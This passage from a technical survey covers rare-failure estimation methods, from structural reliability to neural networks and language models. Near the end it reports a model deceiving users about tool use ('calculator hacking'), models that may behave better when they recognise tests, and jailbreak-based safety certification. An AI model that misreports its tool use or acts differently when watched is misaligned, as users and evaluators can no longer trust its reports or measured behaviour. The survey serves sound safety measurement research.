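The advantage grows as failures become rarer. Estimating a probability of one in a billion takes only three more levels, for a total of 8,200 runs and an error of about 57%. Crude Monte Carlo would need three billion runs to match that error. High accuracy still takes many runs. Reducing the error for one in a million to 10% would take about 119,000 runs, compared with 100 million for crude Monte Carlo.

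Subset simulation's estimates can be skewed, so the 46% should not be read as a symmetric margin. Breitung (2017), in *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, repeated the method 500 times on a simple problem with two inputs and found that the estimates were strongly skewed, but their logarithms were close to normally distributed. If the logarithms are normally distributed, an error of 46% means that about 95% of estimates lie within a factor of 2.4 of the median.

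### Adaptive multilevel splitting

*Bayesian subset simulation* (2016) describes subset simulation as a form of sequential Monte Carlo, which carries a population of samples through a series of distributions. Adaptive multilevel splitting is another form. Its simplest version removes only the safest sample at each step, replaces it with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, and moves the copy with a Markov chain that cannot return to the discarded level. Each removal multiplies the estimated probability by 1 − 1/N, where N is the number of samples. With 1,000 samples, it takes about 13,800 removals to reach one in a million.

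If every copy became fully independent of its original, the relative error would be about 12%, compared with 23% for subset simulation under the same ideal condition. But the smaller steps require at least 14,800 runs instead of 5,500, and usually several times that, because a copy needs more than one move to become independent of its original.

Splitting also works well for random processes that unfold over time. The sampler can copy a partial path that has come close to the rare event and continue each copy with new random draws, so it doesn't need to modify an entire input at once.

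### A surrogate at every level

If one simulation takes an hour, 5,500 of them take more than seven months. The simplest way to save runs is to fit a Gaussian process as in AK-MCS and then apply subset simulation to this surrogate. Zhang and Quek (2022) argue in *Efficient subset simulation with active learning Kriging model* that this still leaves AK-MCS with too few candidates near the failure boundary when failure is very rare.

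The method therefore improves the surrogate at each level. The surrogate is first fitted to a few true runs, 14 for a problem with two inputs. At each level, the learning function selects the candidate with the largest ratio of σ to |μ|, the reciprocal of U, and the target model runs on it. These runs continue until the ratio is at most 0.1 for every candidate, or until ten further runs leave at least 99% of the predicted failures unchanged. The surrogate's predictions then determine the threshold and which Markov chain moves are accepted. All true runs carry over to the next level, where the samples lie closer to failure.

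On a system with two inputs, four failure regions and a failure probability of 1.5 in a million, the method needed an average of 172 true runs over 100 repetitions. Plain subset simulation needed about 306,000 for a similar error. Most of this reduction comes from the surrogate, because once it is good, extra samples require very few true runs. In one example, raising the sample from 10,000 to 60,000 per level took only 27 more. AK-MCS would have needed a pool of about 270 million candidates for a 5% sampling error. Reducing the pool size is also central to Wang and Shafieezadeh's method in *Metamodel-based subset simulation adaptable to target computational capacities*, which adjusts the conditional probability and the number of candidates to the computing power available.

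Zhang and Quek chose their sample size so that the standard formula gave an error of 5%, but the estimates from both methods varied by 8% to 9% between repetitions. The formula assumes that errors at different levels are independent, although each level is built from the one before.

The surrogate also brings back the problem of false safes. If it wrongly rates a region as safe at an early level, the chains will avoid that region at every later level, and the target model will never run there to correct the mistake.

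### When the levels lead the wrong way

Subset simulation can miss a region even with an exact performance function. It assumes that the inputs closest to failure at one level are on the way to the failures that matter. Breitung constructed several examples in which they are not. In the simplest, a system with two standard normal inputs fails when x₁ reaches 4 or x₂ reaches 5. The performance function is the smaller of

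- g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1x₁ up to x₁ = 3.5, and 4 − x₁ beyond it
- g₂ = 2.3 − x₂ up to x₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1x₂ beyond it.

Raising x₁ brings the system closer to failure slowly at first and then quickly, while for x₂ it is the other way round. The share of each level's probability that lies in the direction of x₁ therefore changes dramatically:

| Probability of the level | Share in the direction of x₁ |
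|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50% |
| Failure (3.2 in 100,000) | 99% |

With 500 samples per level there are 50 seeds, and at the second threshold an average of only 0.5 of them lie in the direction of x₁. If none do, the chains will almost never return to that direction, and the method measures only the 1% of failures caused by x₂.

Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran this example 50 times with 500 samples per level. Only nine runs reached the important region. The other 41 gave an average estimate of 2.1 in 10 million, about 150 times too low. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, repeated the test 10,000 times with a conditional probability of 0.2. The average estimate was almost exactly right, but only because a minority of high estimates offset the majority, which were far too low. A typical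 run was off by a factor of about 80, which fell to about 5 with 4,000 samples per level.

An engineer who runs the method once sees nothing wrong, because the samples reach failure and the estimate looks normal. Repeating the run helps, since the results will eventually disagree. But if 82% of runs miss the region, as in Kinnear and DiazDelaO's test, five runs will all miss it 37% of the time. Au and Wang, in a textbook on the method, suggested looking for sharp bends in the curve of estimated probability against threshold. Breitung replies that this curve can't generally reveal the shape of the failure region, and recommends using subset simulation only where another method can confirm the result.

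The performance function causes the trouble in this example. If g were the smaller of 4 − x₁ and 5 − x₂, the system would fail for exactly the same inputs, but samples in the direction of x₁ would dominate from the start and the method would work. Crude Monte Carlo gives the same answer for both functions because it uses only the sign of g. Subset simulation needs a performance function whose intermediate values are a good guide to failure, and a wrong choice may go unnoticed.

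Breitung's objection is weaker where several failure regions are equally important. For a function with four symmetrical regions, only nine of 50 runs found all four, so Breitung expected subset simulation to underestimate the failure probability. Kanjilal and Bect ran it 10,000 times on a nearly identical function and found no underestimation. When the regions are alike, the conditional probabilities are the same in each, so samples from two or three regions still give the right product. Missing a region affects the estimated total probability only if that region differs from those found, but an engineer who wants to repair every weakness still needs to find them all.

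### Keeping several regions alive

Most replies to Breitung keep the levels but stop one region from crowding out the others. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's algorithm looks for samples that are closer to failure than all their neighbours. If it finds several, it divides the input space among them, continues separately in each part and adds up the resulting probabilities. When they demonstrated it on Breitung's example, it kept samples in the direction of x₁ and reached the important region.

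Kanjilal and Bect divide the space by direction from the centre before starting, and give each part its own threshold. When the dividing line separated the two failure regions, the typical error with 500 samples per level fell from a factor of 80 to a factor of about 3, for roughly the same number of runs. When the line cut through the other region and left half of it with the important one, the error did not improve. A drawback of dividing the space is that each threshold depends on fewer samples. On the function with four equal regions, the directional method found all of them but estimated the total slightly less accurately than plain subset simulation.

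*An Efficient Multiple-Point Active Kriging Method for Reliability Assessment* (Gouda, Battisti and colleagues, 2026, ESREL conference) combines a Gaussian process with clustering. At each level, the k-means algorithm sorts the samples into groups of nearby points, and a statistical criterion chooses the number of groups. The method then draws the next level's samples by importance sampling from a mixture of normal distributions, one for each group, instead of using Markov chains. On a system with four failure regions, it needed about 40 true runs and had an error of 2.3%, while an earlier method needed 69 runs and had an error of 0.9%.

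This is a useful saving, but the failure probability was about 2 in 1,000, which AK-MCS can handle with a pool of fewer than 200,000 candidates. The paper's only test below 1 in 1,000 had a single failure region. Clustering also can't protect a region that no sample has reached.

The documentation of OpenTURNS, an open-source statistics library, warns users about the counterexamples in *Subset sampling method* and advises them to use what they know about the physical system. Kanjilal and Bect likewise expect engineers to choose the directions from knowledge of how a structure can fail. Without such knowledge, the obvious choice is to divide the space by the sign of each input, which makes four parts with two inputs but more than a million with 20. All three remedies have been demonstrated only on problems with two inputs, whereas Au and Beck designed subset simulation for problems with many.

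## Have these methods worked on neural networks with a few physical inputs?

The structural benchmarks have at most about 100 inputs, while a camera image can have hundreds of thousands of pixels. In *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by searching over scenes instead of images. They tested a neural network that detects runways in images from an aircraft's front camera. A flight simulator generated the images, and only two inputs varied: the glide slope angle, at which the aircraft descends, and the distance to the runway. With so few inputs, they could use a Gaussian process much as structural engineers do. Their method, Bayesian safety validation, is the most direct application of surrogate-based reliability analysis to a neural network.

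### Fitting a surrogate to passes and failures

A structural simulation returns a margin, but the runway detector either finds the runway or misses it. The Gaussian process therefore has to learn from ones (failures) and zeros (passes). The method first moves each result slightly inwards, from 1 to 1 − ε and from 0 to ε, because the next step would otherwise give infinite values. It then takes the logit, or log-odds, of the shifted value y′:

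z = ln(y′/(1 − y′)) / s,

where s is a scaling constant. With ε = 0.01 and s = 1, every failure becomes +4.6 and every pass −4.6. The Gaussian process predicts z for new inputs, and reversing the steps turns each prediction into a failure probability. The failure boundary lies where this probability is 0.5, which is where z = 0.

The correlation between two inputs is exp(−distance/ℓ), with ℓ fixed at about 0.9. If the only run so far was a failure, the surrogate predicts a failure probability of 83% at a distance of 1 and 54% at a distance of 3. The prediction is 50% far from all runs, because the prior mean of z is zero. A structural surrogate usually predicts safety there, so it is more likely to miss a failure region.

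The logit doesn't restore the information a margin would have given, because a detector that narrowly misses the runway and one that detects nothing both get a logit of +4.6. The surrogate can only estimate how close an input is to failure from the positions of nearby passes and failures.

### Three reasons to run an input

In each round, three learning functions select one input each. Let π(x) be the surrogate's predicted failure probability, σ(x) its standard deviation, f(x) the input distribution, t the round number and α a constant.

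- Uncertainty exploration runs the input with the largest σ(x) · f(x)^(1/αt).
- Boundary refinement runs the input with the largest [π(x)(1 − π(x)) + 0.1σ(x)] · f(x)^(1/αt). The product π(1 − π) peaks at the predicted failure boundary.
- Failure region sampling draws a random input from f, restricted to inputs where π(x) + 0.1σ(x) is at least 0.5.

The exponent 1/αt makes the search start with likely inputs and spread to less likely ones later. With α = 1, an input that is 100 times less likely than another counts 100 times less in the first round, but only 1.6 times less in the tenth.

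For a system that always gives the same result on the same input, the final estimate comes from a grid of 500 × 500 inputs. Each grid point has a weight proportional to f(x), and the estimate is the share of the total weight at points where the surrogate predicts failure. Moss and colleagues call this importance sampling, but it uses true runs only to fit the surrogate, so, like AK-MCS, it can't correct for a failure region that the surrogate missed.

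### Results on known formulas

The first tests used three formulas with two inputs each, so the true failure probability was known. After 999 runs, the errors were 0.7%, 0.7% and 0.1%. On the first formula, whose failure region resembles the runway detector's in shape, crude Monte Carlo found no failures in 252,500 samples. Four simpler schemes used the same Gaussian process but spread their 999 runs over the input space without using earlier results to choose later points. Their errors on that formula were 26% to 58%. On the third formula the advantage was small, and one regular pattern of points did almost as well.

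An ablation, which removes parts of a method to see what each contributes, used the second formula. This one has two separate square failure regions, one less likely than the other. Each combination of learning functions had 90 runs and five random starts:

| Learning functions | Error in failure probability | Share of runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 4.4% | 4% |
| Boundary refinement | 93.7% | 41% |
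| Failure sampling | 21.7% | 71% |
| Exploration and boundary refinement | 18.5% | 19% |
| Boundary refinement and failure sampling | 24.8% | 44% |
| Exploration and failure sampling | 10.1% | 32% |
| All three | 3.6% | 30% |

Boundary refinement alone tends to trace the edge of the first region it finds and leave the other largely unexplored, much as U did on the four-branch function. Exploration alone was almost as accurate as all three together, and with only five starts the difference could easily be due to chance. The other two functions mainly helped find more failures, which is useful to engineers repairing the system.

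The method can also handle systems whose result varies between runs on the same input. For these systems, it reweights the actual runs instead of counting predicted failures on a grid. In one test, a simulated agent had to work out its position on a line, return to the origin and stop. It failed to stop in about 4 of 10,000 ordinary runs. About 9% of the runs that the learning functions selected failed, and the estimate varied less than that of crude Monte Carlo.

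### The runway detector

For the runway detector, Moss and colleagues assumed a normal distribution for the glide slope angle, with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5. Distances ranged from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, with shorter distances more likely. They counted a picture as a failure if the network missed the runway in it.

The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, and the estimate settled after just over 400 runs. The method was good at finding failures: it found 571 in 999 runs, whereas crude Monte Carlo would have found about six.

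The accuracy of the estimate is less certain, because nobody knows the detector's true failure probability. Failures at the estimated rate of 5.8 in 1,000 are not especially rare, so crude Monte Carlo could have provided a valuable check, with an error of 10% from about 17,000 random pictures. The inputs also left out weather, time of day, roll angle and the choice of runway, which account for much of what makes a landing difficult. In 2023 the method was already supplementing traditional procedures in the US Federal Aviation Administration's certification process for an autonomous cargo aircraft.

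### Splitting without a surrogate

Researchers had estimated rare failures of neural networks before this, mostly without a surrogate. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). An image classifier gives each label a score, so a natural performance function is the correct label's score minus the highest other score. The classifier fails when this margin reaches zero.

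The most rigorous test used a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether a violation exists, had shown that the network could violate 172 of the 500 properties it should satisfy. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Crude Monte Carlo missed eight of the rarest violations, even with ten billion samples. Crude Monte Carlo took about three minutes per property, compared with three seconds for splitting.

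In those three seconds, Webb and colleagues used 10,000 samples per level and moved each one 1,000 times, so every level took ten million passes through the network. Structural engineers couldn't run their simulations that many times, but a tiny network is so fast that it needs no surrogate.

They then added random noise to images, changing each pixel by at most a set amount. The images had 784 values for handwritten digits and 3,072 for small colour photographs, and the largest network had about two million parameters. Splitting agreed with crude Monte Carlo wherever failures were common enough for both to work. The colour photographs needed more moves per level, up to 2,000. In one experiment the procedure stopped only when its estimate fell below e⁻²⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, which is far too small for random testing to check.

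Webb and colleagues note that the failures an adversary would look for may be too rare for splitting to find, or may have zero probability under the chosen distribution. *SCARCE* (2026) keeps the levels of subset simulation but learns the performance function from data. It was tested on digit recognition before language models.

### Learning from weaker agents

Splitting needs a graded score, which many tests of trained agents don't provide. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied a simulated humanoid that either stayed on its feet or fell. The best agents fell about once in 110,000 attempts, which gave too few failures to train a predictor. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen much more often during training, so the researchers used those records to train a neural network that predicts the probability of failure from the starting pose and the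 stage of training.

This predictor is a surrogate that supplies the proposal for importance sampling. It is not a Gaussian process, and the method has no learning function for locating the failure boundary. If h(x) is the true probability of failure from start x, the best proposal is proportional to √h(x) · f(x), and the predictor's output replaces h. The square root arises because the outcome is still random once the start is fixed. A start that always fails should therefore get only ten times the extra sampling of one that fails once in 100 attempts, not 100 times. The estimate then comes from reweighted true runs, as in the correction by Dubourg and colleagues.

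The second test was a car-racing game in which 12 numbers described the track and hitting a wall counted as a failure. The results for both tests were:

| Task | Runs with random testing | Runs with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Find one driving failure (median agent) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one humanoid failure (median agent) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate driving failure probability within a factor of 3 | 11,000 | 750 |
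| Estimate humanoid failure probability within a factor of 3 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

The estimates had to be within a factor of 3 of the reference value 95% of the time. The reference values came from 5 million random runs for driving and 20 million for the humanoid, so this is one of the best-checked results in the field. The method reduced the number of runs needed much more for finding a failure than for estimating its probability, because a search can stop at the first failure while an estimate has to cover every important way of failing.

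The method relies on records of weaker agents' failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would be insufficient if the final agent's failures looked nothing like them. Results from a simpler method they tried hint at this problem. That method replayed the starts that had led to failures in training, but one humanoid agent no longer fell from any of those starts and still fell from others. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running crude Monte Carlo in parallel and using its estimate if it finds several failures, which at worst doubles the amount of testing.

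### Dangerous moments in simulated traffic

O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested complete driving systems on a simulated stretch of Californian motorway with five other cars. The performance function was the shortest time to collision during the drive, and a drive counted as dangerous if this fell below a threshold such as 0.14 seconds. About 500 random numbers described each drive, and 404 of them were weights in the neural network that controlled the other cars. This network was trained on recordings of real traffic to imitate human drivers.

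The study used the cross-entropy method, a form of importance sampling without a surrogate. The method draws a batch of drives from a proposal distribution, keeps the most dangerous 1%, shifts the distribution towards them and repeats. In drives from the final distribution, other cars boxed in the tested car, and the cars behind it were faster. This distribution produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous drives as random sampling.

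Importance sampling saved fewer drives when those used to learn the proposal were counted. For the 0.14-second threshold, 100,000 drives from the learned proposal gave a probability of 2.0 in 100,000 with a standard error of 45%, compared with 71% for the same number of random drives. But learning the proposal had taken another 500,000 drives. Crude Monte Carlo with all 600,000 drives would have had an error of roughly 30% to 40%, so importance sampling did not reduce the number of drives needed. It did better on a camera-based driving system, for which 20,000 drives were enough to learn a useful proposal.

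The proposal may also have undersampled some kinds of dangerous drive. At a threshold of 0.19 seconds, it gave an estimate of 1.08 in 1,000, while 1.3 million random drives gave 1.33 in 1,000, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors.

### What has changed since

Researchers studying automated vehicles have tried the engineers' approach more directly. *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis* (2022) fits a Gaussian process to simulated encounters and uses a learning function to estimate the vehicles' accident rate. Adding a faster, less accurate simulator roughly halved the computation needed in most of its tests.

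*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a test whose proposal came from a model that poorly matched the tested car. The estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one. With a better-matched model, the test reached the true rate with far fewer drives than ordinary simulation.

Much of the recent progress has come from better proposals rather than better surrogates. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) tested control systems that suffer a new random disturbance at every time step. A simulated F-16 faced six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 random numbers per flight. The method learns one rule for choosing the next disturbances based on the aircraft's current state, instead of learning a distribution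 over all 1,200 numbers at once.

On four systems with failure probabilities between 2 and 7 in 100,000, the average error with 50,000 runs was 6% to 18%, compared with 28% to 81% for crude Monte Carlo with the same number of runs. The reference values came from ten million random runs, which produce only about 200 failures at the lowest of these probabilities. That makes the reference value uncertain by about 7%, so the smallest reported errors are at the limit of what this comparison can measure.

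Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) applied these tools to commercial software in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*. They added errors to a self-driving truck's perception of a car cutting in front of it. A simple academic driving model crashed in 40.1% of random simulations, but the commercial system had no crashes in 2,000. Two search methods, run for 300 simulations each, then made the commercial system crash in 94.6% and 3.1% of them. Neither figure is a failure probability, because both methods deliberately chose harmful errors and the study did not reweight the results. The only evidence of how often the commercial system crashes comes from the 2,000 random simulations, which give a 95% upper bound of 1.5 in 1,000.

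Other 2026 papers still estimate fairly large probabilities. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) includes a cruise-control system with a failure probability of 8.5 in 1,000 and a quadrotor represented by a Gaussian process. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) applies importance sampling, without the kind of surrogate engineers use, to a robot that fails about 3.6 times in 10,000.

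The recent surrogate most similar to the runway one comes from *Bayesian Data Augmentation for DNN Retraining with Binomial Outcomes* (2026), which fits a Gaussian process to counts of successful and failed drone landings. Counts give the surrogate more information than single results, since nine successes in ten attempts are different evidence from one success in one attempt. But the drone's developers use the surrogate's predictions to choose new training data, not to estimate the probability of a rare failure.

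### What made these problems manageable

The main results differ in whether they use a surrogate and in how well anyone could check them:

| Study and system | Random inputs | Surrogate | Check on the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moss and colleagues, runway detector | 2 | Gaussian process | None |
| Webb and colleagues, collision predictor | 6 | None | Formal verification and 10 billion random samples |
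| Uesato and colleagues, racing | 12 | Neural network | 5 million random runs |
| O'Kelly and colleagues, motorway driving | About 500 | None | 1.3 million random runs |
| Delecki and colleagues, control systems | 20 to 1,200 | None | 10 million random runs |

These problems all have continuous inputs, and similar inputs usually lead to similar behaviour. A runway looks much the same from a 3.0-degree approach as from a 3.1-degree one, so the surrogate can use one run to help predict the results of similar inputs. Having few inputs also helps. A grid with 500 values per input has 250,000 points for the runway detector's two inputs, but would have more than 10³² for the 12 numbers that describe a racing track. Methods without a surrogate worked with more inputs when the problem had usable structure, such as the same kind of disturbance at every time step.

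Simulators made the runs safe and cheap, and they made failure clear, since no grader has to judge whether a simulated car has hit a wall. The definition of failure can still distort the result. O'Kelly and colleagues measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which made sideswipes look more dangerous than front or rear collisions. The simulator may also differ from reality, which Moss and colleagues suggest checking by flying a selection of the safe test points.

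Finally, the researchers could write down an input distribution, based either on recorded traffic or on a plausible assumption about how aircraft approach a runway. The estimate can depend heavily on that choice. Suppose a detector failed only on approaches steeper than 4 degrees. If approach angles were normally distributed with a mean of 3 degrees and a standard deviation of 0.5, its failure probability would be 2.3%. If the standard deviation were actually 0.25, the same network would have a failure probability of about 3 in 100,000, some 700 times lower.

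## What is the input space of a language model, and which prompts should count?

The runway detector's two inputs were numbers on a scale. An approach angle of 3.05 degrees lies between 3.0 and 3.1, and a normal distribution gives the probability of each range of angles. Text has no such scale. A developer can number the tokens in a model's vocabulary, but token 5,001 need not be more similar to token 5,000 than to any other token. Changing one word may turn a request for a bread recipe into a request for a poison recipe, while two prompts with no words in common may mean the same thing.

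The engineering methods need mathematical structure that language model prompts lack. A Gaussian process needs a distance between inputs. Subset simulation needs small moves and a density for deciding which to accept, and importance sampling needs the probability of each input under the original distribution.

Giving every possible prompt the same probability isn't much use, because nearly all of them are long strings of unrelated tokens that nobody would type. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2024) puts the number of possible prompts of up to 2,000 tokens at roughly 1 followed by 10,000 zeros. Whoever estimates a failure probability therefore has to decide which prompts count and how much, and the result depends on that choice. If a model fails on 1 in 1,000 chemistry questions and on nothing else, its failure probability is 1 in 1,000 on a chemistry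 benchmark, 1 in 100,000 for users who ask about chemistry 1% of the time, and zero on a set of history questions.

Testers can take their prompts from five main kinds of source:

| Source of prompts | What testers can compute | What the probability represents |
|---|---|---|
| Formal distribution over tokens | The exact probability of every prompt | Behaviour on mostly artificial text |
| Templates with variable parts | The same, if each variable part has a known distribution | One task or one type of attack |
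| Mix of benign and hostile users | A failure probability for each group, and the total for any assumed mix | A population whose make-up the tester assumes |
| Logged conversations | The share of sampled conversations that fail | Past use of one product |
| Continuous space mapped to text | Small probabilities, through subset simulation | Behaviour on whatever text the mapping produces |

### Distributions written down in advance

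Wu and Hilton draw each token independently from a fixed distribution, so the probability of a prompt is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.1, 0.02 and 0.05 make a prompt with a probability of 1 in 10,000. If a proposal distribution doubles the first token's probability and leaves the others unchanged, the prompt's importance weight is 1/2. Independence makes these calculations easy, but prompts sampled this way rarely form sentences.

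Templates keep prompts readable by fixing most of the text and varying the rest. Kim, Gu and colleagues did this with school maths problems in *Measuring nines of reliability* (2026). For more complicated cases, *Lumos* (2025) introduces a programming language in which testers describe a prompt distribution as a graph. The program randomly samples parts of the graph and turns them into prompts. Each draw is independent, as the usual statistical formulas require.

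Much of the work with templates aims at certification, which means computing a confidence interval for the failure probability over a stated distribution of prompts. To certify models for bias, Chaudhary and colleagues took prompts that differed only in the demographic group mentioned, put the same random prefix in front of each, and checked whether the answers treated the groups differently. The prefixes were random tokens, mixtures of known jailbreaks (texts written to get around safety training), or a jailbreak with noise added to its internal representation. They computed each 95% interval from 50 draws. On one of the two datasets, the automatic bias detector agreed with human judges in 76% of cases, so the interval may be valid for the detector's classifications but misstate how often people would see bias.

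Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, extended certification to whole conversations. For each of 68 harmful goals, such as making a toxin, they generated 100 milder, related questions and linked those with similar meanings. Each conversation was a random sequence of these questions, and in some versions each question had to be linked to the one before it. An adaptive version tended to choose questions closer to the harmful goal after the model answered and further from it after the model refused.

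The choice of distribution affected models differently. On cybercrime goals, the median interval for Claude Sonnet 4 was 3% to 21% for random questions with occasional jailbreaks, and 20% to 47% for the adaptive conversations. For DeepSeek-R1, the random questions were more dangerous, at 72% to 94% compared with 54% to 81% for the adaptive conversations. A tester who used only one distribution would get a misleading idea of how much the two models differ.

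Fifty draws per certificate are too few to measure the probability of rare events. Even if none of the 50 conversations fails, the 95% interval extends to 7.1%, the lowest upper limit that Wang and colleagues reported for any median interval. *BEAVER* (2025) uses 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with an adversarial system prompt (the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message). Certificates work well for failures as common as those in its privacy test, where at least 42% of the adversarial prompts were risky for each of five models, with 95% confidence.

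To get from an attack distribution to a failure probability for real users, the tester must also know how common attacks are. If a share h of prompts is hostile, then

p = h · p(hostile) + (1 − h) · p(benign).

Suppose a model fails on 40% of hostile prompts and never on benign ones. Its overall failure probability p is then 0.4h, where h is the fraction of prompts that are hostile. If h is 1 in 10,000, p is 4 in 100,000, and if h is 1 in a million, p is 4 in 10 million. Because h is usually a guess, p can be uncertain by a factor of 100 even with an excellent estimate of the failure rate on hostile prompts. The developer can look at its logs, but outsiders generally can't, because real conversations are private and AI companies usually cannot share them with independent researchers, as OpenAI's alignment blog explains.

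### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has logs of ChatGPT conversations, and in July 2026 it published a method that uses them directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) pick random user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. The share of replies with a given misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

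This is much closer to real use than any template, but Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, API use, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Anyone who misused the model only in temporary chats would be missing from the sample.

The forecasts were fairly good. Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour and release, they were generally within a factor of 2 to 5 of the rate after release. When a rate changed by at least half, the simulation got the direction right 84% of the time. In the categories also covered by tests built from prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those tests. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, though it gave the better forecast for 11 of 20 categories. It was useful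 mainly where behaviour had changed, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates moved by at least half.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Since those are the right prompts, any gap between that result and the real rate must come from the test environment. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error from using an older model's conversations would have been a factor of about 2.5, so for ordinary chat, past prompts are a decent substitute for future ones.

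An agent's input includes its environment, because much of what the model reads comes from tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and each result depends on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm under study. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model simulate the tool results, using the original transcript, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to some services. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions by OpenAI employees. A GPT-5.4 judge that saw a real and a simulated session side by side mistook the simulated one for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have these extra resources, the judge made that mistake 11.6% of the time.

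Realistic prompts are also harder to recognise as tests, which matters if a model behaves better when it recognises one. When asked to tell evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the samples from each group of conventional tests as evaluations, but only 5.4% of real conversations. On this and two related measures, the results for the simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of those for real ones.

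Outsiders can try the same method on WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. With 100,000 conversations per model, the average error was a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent data. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of comparisons, which is better than chance but hardly reliable enough for a developer to choose between them.

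All of this is crude Monte Carlo, so it gives little information about the tail. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million (the chance is about 10%).

They suggest stratified sampling as a remedy, which applies the idea of importance sampling to groups of conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations concern chemistry and contain all the failures, at a rate of 1 in 100,000. The overall rate is then 1 in 10 million. A million random conversations would yield 0.1 failures on average, whereas a million chemistry conversations would yield ten, each with a weight of 1/100. But the developer needs a log of 100 million conversations to find a million on chemistry, and must already suspect chemistry. Weighting doesn't help if the new model fails on prompts that the log doesn't contain, for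 example because it has a tool that the old model lacked.

### Turning random numbers into prompts

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues instead give up realistic prompts so that they can run subset simulation on the input space. In their method, RARETRAP, described in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (September 2026), each input is a vector of 200 independent standard normal numbers, as in a structural problem, and a fixed rule turns it into a 40-token prompt.

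The rule uses the token embeddings of a small reference language model. An embedding is the list of numbers, often a thousand or more, that represents a token inside the model. Eshra and colleagues call the reference model a surrogate, but it predicts nothing about the target model, so RARETRAP is subset simulation without a surrogate in the engineering sense.

Write z for the 200 numbers. For each position ℓ in the prompt, the rule computes a point in the embedding space,

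e(ℓ) = μ + C^(1/2) · Q · R(ℓ) · z,

and fills the position with the token whose embedding lies nearest to that point. R(ℓ) rotates z in a different way for each position, and Q carries the result into the larger embedding space. C is the covariance of the token embeddings, so C^(1/2) stretches the result in the directions in which real tokens vary most. The average embedding μ centres it. RARETRAP draws Q and the rotations at random once and then keeps them, so the same z always gives the same prompt.

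A toy version has a single number z, two positions, and three tokens A, B and C with embeddings −1, 0 and 1. Leave out the stretching, and let the first position use z and the second −z. Then:

- z below −0.5 gives the prompt "A C", with probability 31%
- z between −0.5 and 0.5 gives "B B", with probability 38%
- z above 0.5 gives "C A", with probability 31%.

The other six prompts of two tokens never occur. With 200 numbers the rule can produce far more prompts, but the probability of a prompt is still the probability of the region of z that leads to it. All 40 positions depend on the same 200 numbers. A small enough change in z leaves most of the tokens unchanged, so the Markov chain can move in small steps between similar prompts. Subset simulation doesn't need to calculate the probability of any single prompt.

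The resulting prompts are short strings of characters from many scripts, with no clear request. One response from Qwen3.5-9B included a guess that the user was testing how the model handled gibberish.

The failures were expensive rather than dangerous. One failure event was an overlong response, usually at least 20,000 tokens. The other was a repetitive response, with a score of at least 0.99 on the scale

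1 − D₂ · D₃ · D₄,

where D₂, D₃ and D₄ are the shares of two-, three- and four-token sequences in the response that are distinct. A response reaches 0.99 if about 22% of each are distinct. OLMo-3-7B ended one response with a lion emoji repeated until it hit the limit. Eshra and colleagues say plainly that their probabilities are not estimates of how often such failures occur in deployment.

### One estimate in full

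For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, a failure was a response of at least 6,000 tokens. Subset simulation needed four levels:

1. Of the first 1,000 prompts, the worst tenth led to responses of at least 492 tokens.
2. After 900 further runs starting from those, the worst tenth reached 1,022 tokens.
3. After another 900, the worst tenth reached 2,243 tokens.
4. After a last 900, a share of 0.233 reached 6,000 tokens.

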